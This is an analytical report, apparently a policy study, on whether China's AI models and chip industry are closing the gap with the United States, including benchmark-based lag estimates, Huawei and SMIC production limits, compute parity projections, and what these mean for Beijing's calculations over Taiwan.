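DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in spring 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been out for 37 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for seven.

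Many observers concluded that China had closed or nearly closed the gap with the U.S. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts Kimi K3 with earlier estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI. The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously suggested that a debated lag of six to nine months had shortened to perhaps three to five.

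DeepSeek released its next flagship, V4.1 Flash, in September, with 552 billion parameters. It beat the much larger V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index at about a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). DeepSeek also reported better results than some leading American models, but early independent evidence pointed to more performance for the money rather than a clear lead in ability (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026).

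Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the Trump administration made new threats after K3's release, amid claims of intellectual property theft. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, finds that Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American developers' scores between August and October 2025. More distillation could explain this, but so could other factors, such as followers having an easier task or training hard for the skills that well-known tests measure.

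American companies have since made distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Chinese flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to tighter blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic and to the new limits on foreign data centres. The two measures reinforce each other, because a developer that can't distil needs more compute of its own.

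### Measuring the lag

Measuring a lag in months means finding out when an American model first reached the ability that the best Chinese model has now. Several groups do this by combining many tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models like students and test questions like exam questions. In its method, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

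p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. CAISI judged that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier.

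Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines test scores in a similar way, accounting for how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with closed ones. It found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025.

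K3's lag depends heavily on the index. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap as a percentage difference in scores on LiveBench, a ranking based on questions, puzzles and tasks. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model scored 9% below the best American one in May and 6% below in June. By September the gap was 3%, with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 81.1 and Anthropic's best model at 83.4, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

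| Measurement | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI since 2023 | Best at each time | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, ECI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many Chinese | 4 months behind on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model 6 months older |
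| scaling01, ECI estimate, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Score 3% lower |

Chinese models do better in users' votes than on most tests. On Arena, where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it costs 40% less. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) mentions a Stanford University report among those that describe China erasing the American lead this year.

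### Why the measurements disagree

Developers choose which results to publish, and public tests can influence how they train their models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is roughly level with American models two months older. CAISI based its eight-month estimate on tests it had fixed in advance, some of them non-public. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores were closer on a well-known set of difficult science questions (90% and 96%) and on one mathematics test (97% and 100%), but tests on which every good model scores at least 90% can't show much of a gap.

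The size of the gap also depends on which subjects are tested. In the 35 test results Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The Artificial Analysis index also gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks, where K3 is strong. In Epoch AI's preliminary results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

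One reason followers' models do so well at programming is that a computer can check the answers. A developer can let a model try a task thousands of times and reward it whenever the program works. Open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run, has no automatic test, so a developer has to rely on human judgement or on another model's. A follower's progress on checkable tasks may therefore exaggerate how close it is to the leaders overall.

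But K3 also did badly at hacking, where success is easy to check. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, K3 failed in all 41 attempts to run its own code on the target, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The safeguards on public American models block some requests for help with attacks, so training on their answers would improve a model's hacking less than its programming.

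A low price can also make a model look more advanced than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. Buyers may reasonably prefer it for that, but a lower price doesn't mean DeepSeek has reached the frontier.

The comparison may leave out the strongest American models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. When CAISI tested it, it completed 57% of the steps in an exploit-writing test, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. On the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, the lag would be a little under nine months. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview in February, so the lag behind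 the models American companies use internally is longer.

China's lag behind unreleased American models may matter more to Beijing than its lag behind released ones. An American company or agency could use an unreleased model for research or cyber operations while Chinese developers could not distil it.

### Is the lag shrinking?

On the broad indices, the lag has been fairly steady. K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months is near the short end of the range since 2023. scaling01's fitted trends for Chinese and American models show a general lag of about six months and never cross in the future. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the Chinese trend is steeper and would overtake the American one in late 2027 if both trends continued.

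LiveBench scores offer some evidence that Chinese models are catching up with American ones. The gap fell from 15% in early 2026 to 3% in September. Still, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese in September. A 3% gap also doesn't show how many months behind Chinese labs are, because that depends on when an American model first reached 81.1, the top Chinese score.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a flagship model and grows when an American one does. Estimates from the week after K3's announcement, before the next American releases, therefore show the lag near its shortest.

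The restrictions of November 2026 could lengthen Chinese labs' lag. If Moonshot released a flagship every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag would therefore grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Other Chinese developers could release models in the meantime, but the same restrictions affect them. Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

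Even before these restrictions, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said it might be widening. Epoch AI was less sure about the longer term, when China may have enough chips of its own. American developers could also pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

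Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a country that stays six months behind the leader is always about seven points behind. It matches each of the leader's advances six months later, and its models reach parity only if they improve faster than the leader's for long enough.

A short, steady lag makes it less dangerous for China to wait on Taiwan, but it doesn't by itself improve China's odds in a war, because American and Taiwanese forces could be using better models the whole time. The evidence on models supports Beijing's hope of not falling far behind much better than its hope of catching up or taking the lead.

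### When a cheaper model is good enough

Some people argue that the lag hardly matters because the advantage will go to the country that uses AI most widely. A factory that inspects parts with a six-month-old model may gain almost as much as one using the latest. If Chinese companies and agencies adopt such models faster than their American counterparts, China could benefit more from AI without its labs catching up.

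Chinese models suit this approach because they are cheap and organisations can run and modify the open-weight ones on their own computers. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, noted a rapid rise in global use of Chinese models. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Epoch AI warns that popularity on OpenRouter is a misleading guide to total use, because most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through it.

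Downloads and low prices don't show how useful a model is, and popularity abroad adds little to China's strength. Serving many users also takes a lot of compute, as DeepSeek's outages after R1's release showed. A good-enough model is most useful for routine work, where small differences in ability rarely matter. It helps less with tasks like finding and exploiting software flaws before an opponent fixes them, where being six months behind can mean losing.

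## Chinese AI chips and dependence on Taiwan

China can already run leading models on chips of its own design, but it can't make nearly enough of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, and that about a third of its chips will contain foreign memory. Chinese chips can therefore replace foreign ones for some uses, but probably not in general before 2030. Progress towards that point gives Beijing a reason to wait, because a war now would interrupt supplies that China still needs. That progress also makes a later war less damaging to China.

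### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory beside it that supplies the data. A foundry prints many copies of a designer's logic die on a silicon wafer by lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern. Memory makers produce the HBM, and a packaging company joins the parts with very dense wiring. Developers also need software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for the chip.

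China is weak at some of these steps and fairly strong at others. Most of the assessments in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Step | Main Chinese companies | Position in late 2026 | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu | Huawei's best chip has half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 | Some designers use foreign foundries |
| Foundry | SMIC | Half the transistor density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's new chips | Imported machines and parts |
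| Lithography | None at the leading edge | Chinese advanced machines unlikely before 2030 | Older imported machines |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | About two generations behind, with low output | Stockpiled and smuggled Korean memory |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Long experience and large scale | Bonding machines, mostly from Europe |
| Software | Huawei | Years behind Nvidia's | Little |

### Huawei's Ascend chips

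Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a query, when a model processes the user's input. The 950DT has faster memory for the next stage, when the model generates its answer. Nvidia's B300 is rated 6.75 times as fast as either version.

Huawei's chip compares better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. The Chinese chip could therefore be reasonable value for work that depends mainly on moving data.

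Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. In September 2026 it brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027 (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). At the event where it announced this change, Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It has also put off selling AI chips outside China because Chinese customers want more than it can supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

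Nvidia is improving its chips too, and Epoch AI expects the gap in speed per chip to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970 is the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That puts Huawei about four years behind in chips, compared with a lag of months for AI models. Somala and Bye (2026) noted the faster schedule in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* but still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

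### SMIC and lithography

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. TSMC prints its finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC has to use older ones and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more error-prone. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage in density until 2030.

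SMIC does not publish its yields, meaning the share of dies that work. Size makes a big difference, because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects occur at random,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work, each measuring 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the formula gives a yield of about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. It gives about 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950, which suggests why Huawei made them smaller. Real yields may be higher, since designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

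Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for Huawei's present needs. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 140 dies of the 950's size fit on a wafer. If 35% of them work, each wafer provides enough for about 25 chips, at two dies per chip. Huawei could then get 1.5 million chips from 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's advanced production at the capacity expected for 2026. SMIC also has to serve phone makers and other chip designers, but something other than the supply of logic dies seems to be holding Huawei back in 2026.

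### "Domestic" chips with dies from TSMC

Many of Huawei's earlier Ascend chips contained parts made in Taiwan. In 2024 Huawei evaded export controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

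Two million logic dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, which contain two each, if none failed during packaging. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs, which contain one each, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Those chips contain about 2.4 million logic dies. If a fifth of chips fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about three million dies to make them.

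TSMC could therefore have supplied up to two-thirds of the dies for these chips. The share is lower if Huawei still has some of the TSMC dies in stock. Either way, Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce on their own. The 950 is a better test because Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC to make it.

### Memory is the bottleneck

Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, just before new export controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, using memory from several sources.

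| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would have Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory.

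China's HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Huawei has to share CXMT's output with other chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce chips equivalent to about one million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11%.

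More memory alone won't solve the problem, because Huawei's logic dies will fall further behind Nvidia's even as its memory supply grows. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte as Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory, but its chips will deliver nine times as much speed per gigabyte.

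Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking one logic die on top of another, a packaging technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that this raised transistor density by 54% in a 2026 phone chip. The technique is much harder to use with large, hot AI chips, and Huawei doesn't plan to use it in the Ascend line until 2030. Nvidia will probably stack denser dies in 2028.

Export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines that Huawei's partners need for stacking. The Dutch company Besi, a leading supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. China can therefore develop the technique with European equipment, but a war could cut off new machines and maintenance. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

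### Running models and training them

Chinese chips are already useful for running models. On 2 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to users on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek says the chips handle a large volume of users' requests. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, reports that with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

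These are good speeds for a live service, but DeepSeek's system could reuse earlier calculations for 97.2% of the input, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast the chips process long inputs that are entirely new. They also don't show how much of DeepSeek's traffic still runs on Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis wrote earlier that most of it ran on Western chips.

Switching to a new type of chip is easier for running a model than for training one, because a trained model's parameters no longer change. Engineers can tune the software for one model and one type of hardware, and divide users' requests among separate groups of chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections or unreliable software can leave many of them idle.

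DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the South China Morning Post still described the best Chinese models as dependent on advanced American chips for training.

Chinese chips show signs of progress, though. Huawei said that its chips were used for part of the training of the smaller V4-Flash, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. In an analysis of Chinese compute, Epoch AI predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, but could train on domestic ones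 at extra cost if they had to.

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Its newest system joins up to 8,192 Ascend chips, while a standard Nvidia rack joins 72. Every chip in the Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, data may have to pass through several shared links, so the software must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's systems can narrow the performance gap with Nvidia, but they need more power and have more parts that can fail.

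Domestic chips can also help with training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong of CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, told Science and Technology Daily that moving more live services to Chinese chips would free advanced hardware for developing the next models. This is probably the most important way Ascend chips can help Chinese model development in the next few years.

### The compute gap

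Estimates of the gap range from about twofold to 26-fold because they measure different things. The first two rows of the table use H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an H100's.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute produced in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 |
| Large AI sites, Horinger and Colossus 2 | 81,000 H100e | About 1.1 million H100e | 14 |
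| Share of the world's AI compute in 2025 | 15% | 70% | 5 |
| Data-centre power capacity in 2026 | Over 24 GW | 56 GW | 2 |

The comparison of Huawei with Nvidia shows how far apart the two industries are, but it isn't quite a comparison of countries, because Nvidia sells chips around the world and the figures leave out other designers on both sides. The shares of world compute, which *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites from Epoch AI, include the many Nvidia chips already in China. The power figures, from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), show that China has plenty of buildings and electricity, but they don't measure what the machines inside can do.

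Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which together provide 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

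The gap between China's largest site and the world's largest is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100e at the campus in early 2028, about 75% more than now. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But China is planning bigger sites. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes one of about a gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

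China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to official figures reported in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If the government still counts at 16-bit precision, as it did in 2025, that is about 2.2 million H100e. Capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, then rose by 37% in the next six months. This uneven growth could reflect irregular purchases or a change in what officials count.

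China also uses a lot of compute abroad. Before Washington's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported an estimate of one million H100e in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is equal to nearly half of China's domestic capacity, so the new rule could take away more compute than several years of growth in Huawei's output could replace.

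Imports could have a similarly large effect in the other direction. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. For the next few years, decisions in Washington will probably affect China's compute more than anything Huawei does.

### How long parity in compute would take

If China's compute grows faster than America's, the gap shrinks by the same factor each year. The time to parity is

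years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(Chinese growth ÷ US growth)

Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China and its total grows 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grows threefold a year, China catches up in about 12.6 years (ln(10) / ln(3 ÷ 2.5)). If it grows fourfold, China catches up in about 4.9 years. If both totals grow at the same rate, the United States keeps its tenfold lead.

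Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would be nearly 200 times smaller than Nvidia's in 2026 and about 100 times smaller in 2028. The estimates imply that output would grow about 2.95-fold a year for Huawei and 2.09-fold for Nvidia. At those rates, by the same formula, Huawei would match Nvidia's yearly output in about 2041.

Epoch AI also considers a much more optimistic scenario for growth in Chinese memory production, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even then, its output would be about a seventh of Nvidia's in 2028. If both companies kept growing at the implied rates, Huawei would catch up with Nvidia between about 2034 and 2037.

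| Comparison | Starting gap | Chinese growth per year | US growth per year | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| Illustration | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Illustration | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Never |
| Huawei and Nvidia, Chinese HBM only, from 2026 | 200 | 2.95 | 2.09 | 15 |
| Huawei and Nvidia, optimistic HBM, from 2028 | 100 | 3.5 to 4.2 | 2.09 | 6.5 to 9 |
| National totals, recent Chinese growth, from mid-2025 | 4.7 | 2.77 | 2.5 (assumed) | 15 |
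| National totals, official Chinese target | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 (assumed) | Never |

TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) describes an official target that implies growth of only about 40% a year from June 2026 to the end of 2030. China may well exceed that target. Tao cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that China would have 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025, but the official total was 1,590, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

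All these dates are sensitive to small changes in growth. In the first illustration, raising Chinese growth from 3 to 3.3 shortens the wait from 12.6 years to 8.3. No one can predict either country's growth that precisely ten years ahead, and a shortage of electricity or money could slow American construction. Still, China would reach parity in compute before the early 2030s only if it did much better than these estimates or the United States did much worse.

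China probably won't match the United States in computing power for at least nine years, which weakens the case for waiting. In the two-date model, an improvement in China's odds nine years away was too late to justify passing up an attack already worth making. If Beijing is waiting for better chips, it is more likely waiting until it has enough of them than until it has as many as the United States.

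### Self-sufficiency makes a later war cheaper

China would be self-sufficient if it could meet its essential needs without foreign supplies, even with far less compute than the United States. It could reach that point years before it matched US compute.

Until then, a war over Taiwan would hurt China's AI industry, which would probably lose access to the computing it rents abroad, any legal imports of Nvidia chips and much of the smuggled Korean memory. SMIC could lose spare parts and maintenance for its foreign machines. Some of these losses would come from sanctions by the United States, Japan, South Korea and European countries rather than from damage to Taiwan, so a Chinese substitute for TSMC wouldn't be enough to avoid them. If Beijing waits, it can reduce these losses by building up Chinese suppliers.

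In the two-date model, self-sufficiency in chips lowers C, the cost of war. Suppose an attack has a 48% chance of success, success is worth 100, and C is 50, including 5 for lost chips and equipment. The attack is worth 48 − 50 = −2, so Beijing prefers peace. Once China no longer needs those supplies, C falls to 45 and the attack is worth 3, so Beijing prefers war even though the PLA is no stronger.

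The same progress that gives Beijing a reason to wait in the 2020s could therefore remove one of its reasons for restraint in the 2030s. How much this matters depends on how the harm from losing chips compares with the other harms of a war, which would also disrupt China's trade, energy imports and finances, and could kill very large numbers of people. Chip independence would change Beijing's decision only if Beijing already saw war as nearly as good as peace.

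The reported Chinese proposal to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries would speed up this process. SMIC would gain customers, money and experience. But companies that now order chips abroad would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and for scarce Chinese memory, so China might have less compute for several years. Beijing would be accepting some of the losses from a rupture early, and would have less to lose if one came. The proposal isn't evidence of a plan for war, because Washington could tighten its rules on foreign foundries at any time, and that alone gives China reason to prepare.

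If a war stopped TSMC's production, Nvidia would lose almost all its new chips, while Huawei could continue on a smaller scale. But China would need a long time to match the chips already in American data centres. If China has the equivalent of 2.2 million Nvidia H100s and American capacity is five times that, the difference is about nine million. Huawei would need ten years to make that many at its 2026 rate, and a war would probably slow its production.

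### TSMC's factories in Arizona

The United States is trying to reduce its own dependence on Taiwan. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024 with a 4 nm-class process. As of January 2026, the company planned to start mass-producing 3 nm chips at a second factory in the second half of 2027. It was also building a third factory, to open by the end of the decade, for 2 nm and more advanced chips. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for these chips will eventually be in Arizona.

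Advanced packaging has been slower than chipmaking to move to the United States. When Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC also introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation after Rubin to use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process in 2028, before TSMC's third Arizona factory is due to open. Until about 2030, a blockade of Taiwan would probably cut off most of Nvidia's best chips.

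As the Arizona plants expand, Beijing has less to gain by attacking Taiwan or cutting it off to slow American AI, because American developers could keep receiving some advanced chips. But if American companies could manage without Taiwanese factories, a president might also be less willing to risk a war with China to defend Taiwan. In the model, Beijing would then expect an attack to be more likely to succeed.

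Washington has reasons besides chips to support Taiwan, and its commitment to the island is decades older than the AI boom. Even with 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, the United States would still depend on Taiwan, since losing the other 70% would be a severe shock. The effect on American policy is therefore likely to be gradual, and smaller than the most pessimistic versions of the "silicon shield" argument imply.

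Which country reduces its dependence first could matter more. If factories in Arizona can make and package advanced chips while China still needs foreign memory and chipmaking machines, a war would harm Chinese AI developers more, relative to American ones, than it would now. If China becomes self-sufficient first, a war would harm it less, while American developers would still depend on Taiwan. Under current plans, the United States would reduce its dependence earlier, but neither country is likely to be free of foreign suppliers by 2030.

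## Whether waiting would give China a military edge from AI

AI will probably make the PLA better at finding ships, directing drones and breaking into computer networks. But China's odds in a war over Taiwan improve only if the PLA gains more than the forces it would be fighting, which are adopting AI too. The PLA is clearly experimenting on a large scale, though outsiders know little about which systems work. The effect also depends on the operation, because cheap AI-guided weapons make it more dangerous for anyone to move ships near Taiwan, which hurts China if it attempts a landing but hurts Taiwan in a blockade.

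### What AI could add to each task

Most tasks in a blockade or landing call for a model that is fast, reliable and small. Cyber operations are the main exception.

| Task | What AI could add | Model needed | What else limits the PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ships and launchers | Faster sorting of images, radar and sonar data | Small and specialised | Sensors, decoys, time to aim and fire |
| Directing drones | Navigation and target recognition without a radio link | Small enough to run on board | Range, weather, trained operators |
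| Planning logistics | Better loading and repair schedules | Good-enough | Ships, ports, accurate records |
| Cyber operations | Faster discovery and use of software flaws | Frontier, against well-defended networks | Access gained before the war, repairs by the defender |
| Command decisions | Summaries, forecasts, options | Good-enough for summaries, perhaps frontier for complex plans | Trust, and no sure way to check the answers |

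In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the tenders on targeting were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike.

Faster analysis is valuable because ships move. An hour after a satellite spots a warship travelling at 30 knots, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After 15 minutes, the circle covers only about 180. Software that cut the delay from an hour to 15 minutes would shrink the search area 16-fold, even with the same satellites and missiles.

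A blockading force would find its targets more easily, since most merchant ships broadcast their position. Taiwan's truck-mounted missile launchers are harder to find because they can hide, fire and move. The PLA has asked for software to detect camouflaged personnel and to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. Even so, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect the PLA to struggle with targets it hasn't planned for. Their CSIS study, *Peace Disease*, which is based partly on interviews with foreign officers who have dealt with the PLA, also calls submarine warfare the PLA's Achilles' heel. AI can pick out faint sounds in sonar data, but only if the PLA first learns what the sea normally sounds like. Many of its tenders are for measuring the sea's noise, salinity and temperature.

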